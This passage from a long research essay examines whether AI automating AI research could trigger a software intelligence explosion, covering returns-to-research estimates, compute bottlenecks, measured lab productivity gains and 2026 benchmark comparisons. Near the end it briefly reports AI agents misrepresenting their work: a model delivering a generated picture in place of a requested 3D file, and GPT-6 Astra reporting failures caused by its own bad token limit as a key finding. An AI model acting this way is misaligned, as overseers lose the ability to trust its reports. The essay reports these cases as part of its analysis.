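The first doubling might also take much less than 8 months. If AIs suddenly multiplied research effort by ten, and λ was 0.6, software would improve about four times as fast from the start, and the ten doublings would take 15 months. With r at 0.8, the same boost would cut the time for ten doublings to 28 months, even though progress would be slowing throughout. A large new workforce of AIs could therefore produce several years' progress quickly without self-sustaining acceleration.

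### Estimates of r

Past growth rates give an estimate of r. If software has improved at a steady rate, the growth in research effort must have just offset the growing difficulty:

λ × growth rate of R = β × growth rate of S

r = λ/β = growth rate of S / growth rate of R

The parameter r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued from past trends that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden added the initial jump in research effort and the distance to software's limits. Tadepalli lists their values of r alongside one that Erdil and colleagues derived from computer chess in 2024 and two that Ho and Parker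 Whitfill published in 2025.

| Source | Data | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | efficiency trends in several fields | none | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
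| Tadepalli | cost of running language models, pooled with training efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below 1. The agreement is also weaker than it looks, because Davidson and Houlden say that both Forethought papers draw heavily on the same earlier set of estimates.

The answer depends mainly on which measure of software progress is used to calculate the ratio r. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year. Relative to that growth, the hardware-adjusted fall in prices gives an r of about 1.4, and Ho and colleagues' training estimate gives about 1.15. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments give about 0.1 if only the gains that appear at every scale count. That is too low for fixed hardware, because it leaves out the large gain that the transformer would have brought even if computers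 had stopped improving in 2017. The other two values are too high, because they include gains that came only with larger machines. The right figure is somewhere in between, and 1 is well inside that range.

Davidson and Houlden estimate that, if AIs had already taken over all of AI research, there would be about a 60 per cent chance of a software intelligence explosion fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year. They put the chance of it fitting in more than ten years of progress at about 20 per cent.

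### When AIs can do only part of the research

The equation treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Yudkowsky had made a similar point using the example of six chimpanzees.

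Tadepalli's model therefore tracks both the share of research tasks that AIs can do and how much work they get through on those tasks. If AIs only become more efficient, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If they only learn to do more tasks, the same chips have to cover more work, and the total supply of AI labour doesn't grow. A software intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough.

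To estimate the first, Tadepalli uses the "time horizon" published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing it. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of the growth to software. From the mix of short and long tasks in METR's tests, Tadepalli infers that each doubling lets AIs take over about 60 per cent of the work still left to people. This inference is the shakiest step, because METR chose the tasks to test AIs rather than sampling them from a laboratory's work.

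With these inputs, the return on widening the range of tasks is 3.45 and the return on efficiency is 1.07. Both have to exceed 1, and they did in 49 per cent of cases when Tadepalli varied the inputs across their plausible ranges. The paper says this share is not a probability. Nearly half of the uncertainty came from one input, the rate at which AI becomes more efficient to run.

### Whether computing power holds research back

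AI researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether a new idea works. If a company adds a million researchers but no chips, the extra researchers may just end up waiting for the chips it already has. How much this matters depends on how easily labour can replace computing in research, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 0, neither can replace the other, and when it is 1 or above, adding labour alone can raise output without limit.

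Suppose that labour and computing matter equally and σ is 0.5. If both start at 1, the standard formula reduces to:

output = 1 / (0.5/computing + 0.5/labour)

With labour at 10, output is 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. With unlimited labour, the second term falls to zero and output is 2.

| Labour, with computing fixed | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
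| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | no limit | no limit |

If σ is below 1, research effort eventually stops growing however good the software gets, and β then slows progress. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, enough that human researchers alone could set one off. Whitfill and Wu (2025) consider this fairly implausible in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*.

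One study tried to estimate σ, which measures how easily computing can replace labour, from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If computing gets cheaper relative to wages and companies respond by buying far more of it for each employee, it is probably replacing labour. The companies' behaviour fits this pattern when computing is measured by the raw number of operations, and the estimate of σ is 2.58.

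The second specification counts experiments near the size of each company's largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each operation became cheaper. Companies still spent a smaller share of their money on wages, which suggests that their researchers could not do without the experiments. The estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

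The same 27 observations therefore imply either that labour can easily replace computing or that it can't replace it at all. Which is right depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the models, and Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two. Their data are also weak. They had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development computing that year for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. A constant error would not affect the results, but the ratio may well have changed over ten years.

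One reply to the pessimistic result is that clever researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size gives a reliable answer, a company can run a thousand times as many. But small experiments have misled researchers before. From 2020, AI companies followed a rule for balancing model size and data that was wrong partly because researchers had worked it out on small models. Innovations whose advantage grows with scale are also the easiest to miss in a small test.

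Another reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so software improvements relieve the shortage they create. This works if experiments can stay the same size. But Whitfill and Wu point out that if the company also uses the better algorithms to train a stronger model, full-scale experiments grow in proportion, and the company can run only the same number as before.

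Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from April 2026, takes a middle position:

speed of algorithmic research = labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

In this case, where σ is 1, extra labour always helps, but each 1% increase in labour raises research input by only 0.55%. On fixed hardware, r would therefore have to exceed about 1.8 for progress to accelerate. Of the central estimates in the earlier table, only the one from language models is that high. The essay treats the formula as reliable for increases of up to about thirtyfold, far less than an explosion would involve.

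Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive and suggest that companies settle the matter with an experiment that gives randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computing. Using AI labour would make the trial cheaper.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and its AI model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code merged as of May. Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI had raised their output about fourfold.

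Such impressions can be badly wrong. In a 2025 METR trial, software developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. The developers used much weaker models than Anthropic's staff did, but a fourfold gain is also far more than outsiders estimate.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, instead estimated the productivity gain from the increase in code. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, producing eight times as much code makes them √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. He lowered this to about 2.5 because AI tends to speed up the least important code most, though others at METR disagree. If AI-written code is also nearly twice as long as it needs to be, the figure falls to about 2. Redwood Research guessed only 1.55.

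Faster researchers do not speed up AI progress by the same amount, because computing matters too. Redwood Research also assumes that algorithms produce two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs the rest. Its formulas give these results if computing stays the same:

| Estimate | Researchers' speed | Algorithmic research | AI progress overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 1.55 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
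| Kwa | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Anthropic staff poll | 4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

Even the highest estimate is less than a doubling of the overall rate. This fits Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had fallen "well short" of doubling its pace of progress.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that AI agents worked fewer total hours than the company's research staff until June, but by mid-August they worked 3.1 days for every day the staff worked. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though they also had more computing power. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated researcher by March 2028.

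Agents still needed at least one human intervention in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and they did very little high-level planning. Researchers also evidently had more experiments to run than chips to run them on. When new security rules cut the chips available for experiments with OpenAI's strongest class of model by 59 per cent in August, experiments with other models took up most of the freed capacity within a week.

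The evidence on AI models' research judgement is mixed. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked models what they would have done. Its best model in April 2026 proposed a better step 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for its best model in November 2025. But where the researcher had already made a strong choice, models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. In another project, AI agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap they were asked to close, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the solution did not carry over well to full-sized models.

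Cunningham and colleagues used figures like these to ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. By their calculation, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. If AI had made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive over that range, each point would have added about 9 per cent:

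4^(1/16) = 1.09

If each point had added 15 per cent, researchers would have become more than nine times as productive. With Kwa's 2.5 in place of 4, each point adds only about 6 per cent. These are averages over a period when the gain per point was probably rising, so the latest models may be closer to the threshold than the averages suggest.

Crossing the threshold would still not guarantee superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which requires performing much better than humans in practically every field. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely to come first in work that a computer can check, such as making training code run faster. Some of that work has limited room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. AIs might make very rapid progress on such tasks, and on mathematics and programming,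 but improve slowly at research judgement or dealing with people. But a narrow system could find an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, and later models could use it to learn the skills that system lacked.

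## Placing today's AI systems on the scale

An AI's grade depends on the tasks, the people it is compared with, and how much time and money each side may spend. With different choices, the same AI can rank far above human level or well below it.

A physics test shows how much these choices matter. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) gave five AI agents 50 unpublished problems from current research in theoretical physics. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with web access, solved 49. A world expert in the right specialty could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, so Astra roughly matched the right expert for each problem on accuracy. No physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50, so Astra was far ahead of any one person. But people had chosen the problems and knew that each had a definite answer, so the test did not cover the work of finding such problems.

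### What a fair test would need

Ideally, researchers would draw tasks at random from a field's real work and give them to people and AIs with the same information. They would record the time and cost, and judges would mark the results without knowing who produced them. To separate speed from quality, the researchers would also give people as much thinking time as the AI effectively had, as Stross's test requires. None of the tests described here does all of this.

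Placing an AI system on the scale requires a human score on the same test. The *GDPx* test (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) covers chip design, law, finance, AI self-improvement and other fields, and the best model scores 12 per cent. That would be a poor result if skilled people scored 80 per cent, but a superhuman one if they scored 3 per cent.

### Results above human level

The strongest results are in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, a flow that starts out smooth can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for an answer since 2000. AI also proved the "dying percolation conjecture", which concerns grids whose links are open or closed at random. It states that there is no infinite connected cluster at the critical density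 of open links, above which one appears. Chandra and colleagues cite both results and note that the people prompting the agents sometimes had no formal mathematical expertise.

With these proofs, AIs outdid everyone who had worked on the problems, which is the most demanding human comparison available. But the problems are not a random sample of open problems, and a list of successes leaves out those that AIs tried and failed to solve.

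FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of a mathematics test from Epoch AI, avoids that difficulty because its problems are fixed in advance. A program can check the answers. The best model scored about 5 per cent when the tier came out in July 2025. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version in September 2026, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The test compares models' answers with an answer key, not with people's results, so the score shows that Astra can do very hard mathematics but not how much better it is than a mathematician.

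The physics test has a clearer human comparison. Chandra and colleagues asked specialists for problems whose answers nobody could guess or look up. Many contributors wrote theirs by changing the conditions of a calculation they had recently published. One problem, about black holes, was an earlier calculation redone in four dimensions instead of five. It took one of the original researchers about a day. Before modern AI agents, the few other people able to do it would have needed several days.

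Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but when the specialists checked, they found the mistakes in their own solutions. The one problem Astra missed, which no agent solved, was to find an equation that would produce a given curve.

The problems were what the paper calls "turn-the-crank" research, which uses known techniques to extend a known result. Some contributors had also used AI to solve them, so the answers may have leaked. Still, a grade of at least Virtuoso (the 99th percentile of skilled adults) on the *Levels of AGI* scale seems safe for calculations of this kind.

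### Results below human level

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, tests AI systems on 240 real freelance projects, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. The score is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good.

The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, less than eight months after the previous record was a few per cent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

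The early rise came partly from better models and partly from changes in how they were run. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer models better tools, up to 24 hours a project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it judged the work satisfactory or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 a project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token.

Human parity on this index is somewhere below 100 per cent, because if a second professional did the same projects, judges would probably prefer the first one's work some of the time. Nobody will know where parity is until people take the test too. A score of 41.3 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the AI is 41.3 per cent of the way to human level.

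Epoch AI instead judged models by the standard it applies to its own staff. In the first round (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), six models each tried 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task, without help.

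In that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) still count this as failing in *We tried to automate Epoch*, because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks without a clear specification. When asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style, Fable 5.1 included so much that readers would have struggled to find the point. It had become good enough at basic charts, however, that the researchers dropped that task from the tests and partly automated it in their daily work.

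In the second round, in November, none of the six newer models met the standard on any task. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, puts Fable 5.2 at 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra at 65 per cent. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, so their grade depended on whether they were compared with an employee or a contractor.

The video game Slay the Spire gives a cleaner comparison with the best human players. Players build a deck of cards and fight in turns, so quick reactions don't help. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months the best models went from struggling to win to winning more than 90 per cent of games at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 17 per cent, while top human players win an estimated 85 per cent. To check whether the models were relying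 on what people had written about an old game, the researchers also tested them on its 2026 sequel. At the sequel's hardest setting, which is easier than the original's, Astra won 35 per cent of games, compared with about 95 per cent for top players.

| Test | Compared with | Who checks | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | an answer key | a program | 97.6% |
| TheoPhysEval | specialists' own solutions | a program | 98% |
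| Slay the Spire, hardest level | top players, about 85% | the game | 20% |
| Remote Labor Index | one paid professional per project | human judges | 41.3% |
| Epoch AI's work tasks | the standard for its employees | human graders | 82%, no task passed |

### Speed, repeated attempts and judgement

Astra's run on the physics problems cost $116, or $2.33 a problem. If an expert's day costs $400, the agent did the work for less than a hundredth of the price. Its speed can be estimated from the 920,000 tokens it wrote and the 67 tokens a second that Artificial Analysis measured:

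920,000 / 50 = 18,400 tokens a problem

18,400 / 67 = about 275 seconds

That is under five minutes of writing per problem, plus the time its scripts and searches took. Specialists can solve these problems given a day, and an eight-hour day is about a hundred times as long as Astra's writing time, so its lead over the right specialist looks like weak superhumanity, the kind that comes from speed. Its breadth is a different kind of advantage. Astra still solved 46 problems without web access, which suggests that it had memorised much of the research literature. A person given the same papers would need years to learn them all.

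Speed doesn't explain why Astra did better than the other agents. They had the same tools, and most of them wrote far more.

| Agent | Solved with web access | Solved without | Tokens written with web access | Cost with web access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | 0.9 million | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | 7.2 million | $240 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | 5.8 million | $95 |
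| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | 23 million | $37 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | 9.7 million | $312 at list price |

DeepSeek's model produced 25 times as many tokens as Astra and solved little more than half as many problems. Tokens are only a rough measure of computing, because a larger model does more computation per token. DeepSeek's whole run cost only a third as much as Astra's, but Opus cost twice as much as Astra and solved three fewer problems. Most of the difference between these agents must therefore come from their software, although their developers needed a great deal of hardware to train it. Each agent had only one full run, so gaps of a few problems could be luck.

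Repeated attempts are another way to turn hardware into results. If an AI has a chance p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 63 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts and a more than 99 per cent chance in 500. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues tested repeated attempts on real software bugs. A DeepSeek model fixed 15.9 per cent of the bugs with one attempt each and 56 per cent with 250. The best system of the time fixed 43 per cent with one attempt each, so extra hardware had let a weaker model beat a stronger one. But if every bug had had the same 15.9 per cent chance of being fixed on each attempt, 50 attempts would have fixed nearly all of them, so some were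 evidently beyond the model however often it tried.

The extra attempts also help only if something can pick out the right answer. Brown and colleagues could check the bug fixes by running software tests. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) had a small model write 100 answers to each school mathematics problem and trained a second model to choose among them. With this help, the small model slightly outscored a model about thirty times its size that answered each problem once. Beyond about 400 answers per problem, the results got worse because the small model produced wrong answers that the second model rated highly.

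This probably accounts for much of the gap between mathematics and freelance work. A program can check a formal proof, so a company can run thousands of attempts and keep the one that passes. Nothing comparable exists for an advertisement. The Center for AI Safety's automatic judge for the Remote Labor Index passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator instead of the 3D model the client wanted, and a judge has to open the 3D file to notice. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion AI agents in the near future, if they run on cheap models, but more copies would not fix poor judgement of quality and would mostly produce more work for someone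 else to sort.

The famous proofs are harder to classify. Mathematicians had spent whole careers on the Navier–Stokes problem, so an AI that solved it with the equivalent of a few years' thinking would seem to have thought better, not just faster. At 300,000 tokens an hour, roughly what the leading models write, 10 billion tokens would equal about 17 working years. Ten trillion would equal about 17,000, and the amount of thinking could then reasonably explain the result. To call the result strongly superhuman, we would need to know which figure is closer to the total number of tokens used, including failed attempts.

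### The forecast of a sharp rise

In 1998 Yudkowsky forecast a "sharp snap upwards" past human level, while More expected it to take years, decades or longer. AI systems have now crossed some or all of the human range in several fields, which allows a rough check of both forecasts.

| Field | Near the bottom of the range | Past the people compared | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1966 | 2006 | 40 |
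| Go | 1968 | 2017 | 49 |
| Recognising objects in photographs | 2013 | 2015 | 2 |
| Mathematics problems with a definite answer | 2021 | 2026 | 5 |
| Freelance computer projects | 2025 | not yet | – |

The dates are approximate, and some ranges are wider than others. In 1968 Albert Zobrist's Go program could beat only complete beginners. The photograph range runs between the error rates of just two people, 12 and 5.1 per cent, which Olga Russakovsky and colleagues reported in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2015). The mathematics range starts with the study by Cobbe and colleagues, whose largest model got only a little over half of the school problems right, even with a trained checker.

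AI systems crossed the top part of the mathematical range fastest. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025. The Navier–Stokes proof came fourteen months later. Fourteen months is much longer than the days or hours that Yudkowsky considered possible in 2001, but it is at the very short end of what More expected.

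Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broader measure, rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and by 14 points a year after they appeared in September 2024. Thirteen models set a new record between then and June 2026, and none of the gains looks like a sudden jump. The largest was 6 points, from o1-mini to o1 in late 2024, and no later one was much more than 3.

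The latest scores are above the line, which gave 168 for mid-November 2026, with a 90 per cent range of 164 to 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which would put it about five months ahead of the line. Part of this gap may come from the measurement. Epoch AI changed its method on 4 November, and even before that GPT-6 Astra's score had moved from 166 to 169.

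Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early results on four measures of AI capability, then checked how well each curve predicted later results. The curves included a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. On three of the measures, two straight lines predicted best, a steeper one for reasoning models and a shallower one for other models. Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the data don't rule out future acceleration. The fourth measure, a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

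This index also has arbitrary units, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a straight line on it doesn't prove that ability grows steadily. The same is true of chess ratings. The index also has no score that marks human level.

More importantly, Yudkowsky's forecast was about an AI that understands and rewrites its own architecture. Engineers produced the rises in the table by designing and training new systems, though with increasing help from AI. The record therefore counts against the idea that any improving AI passes human level in days. It is weaker evidence about a seed AI, since nobody has built one that works without people directing it.

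### One scale or several

Some people conclude from the uneven results that a single scale is useless. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between what AI achieves on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that superintelligence will follow.

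The Remote Labor Index provides evidence against a single scale of difficulty. If there were one, AIs should fail more often on projects that take people longer, but the Center for AI Safety found no such trend. Current models finish in minutes some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours, yet they can't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. The finding is also a problem for estimates of AI progress based on METR's time horizons, which assume that longer tasks are harder.

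It is less clear whether the gap is still growing. When the two tests came out in 2025, the best scores were about 5 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 2.5 per cent on the Remote Labor Index. By September 2026 they were about 77 points apart, and by November only 56. The gap narrowed partly because the mathematics score could hardly go higher. Points on different tests also aren't equivalent. Still, the best score on the Remote Labor Index, which tests open-ended freelance work, nearly doubled that autumn.

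A single scale works better for comparing AIs with each other. The Center for AI Safety lists Fable 5's Remote Labor Index score with those of seven other models. Seven of the eight also have scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the two indexes rank them in the same order except for two pairs of neighbours. But GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tie on the capabilities index and are 17 points apart on Epoch AI's own work. A high position on the index can also hide differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 has 167.

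Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, tries to keep one overall grade by allowing for gaps in ability. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, and he calls Fable 5.2 "almost" that. This description is close to Hall's diahuman stage, in which abilities cross the human range at different times, and is probably the best single label for the systems of late 2026. They are far from superintelligence as Bostrom defines it, which allows no such gaps.

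Grades are still informative within a single field. The best systems are superhuman at mathematics with checkable answers. They match experts at specialist physics calculations and are much faster. They are below professional level at commissioned design work, and far below the top players at the hardest level of the video game Slay the Spire.

AI research is the field that matters most to the argument about superintelligence. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* argues that a system's label is unimportant compared with its ability to redesign and upgrade itself reliably. An AI that is good enough at AI research could improve its own abilities in other fields, so a poor score in animation, for example, would be only a temporary obstacle.

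Much of AI research is programming, where the models are fast and tests can catch their mistakes. The rest includes choosing a question, designing an experiment and interpreting the result. Chandra and colleagues found from experience that agents are weak at the equivalent work in physics. The agents proposed problems full of details that physicists would find uninteresting, and they were poor at switching from a problem that proved too hard to an easier one that was still worth solving.

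Hong and colleagues saw a similar weakness when GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their token limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs ended without an answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A superhuman coder, as *AI 2027* defines it, might not need the judgement to catch this error, but a superhuman AI researcher would.
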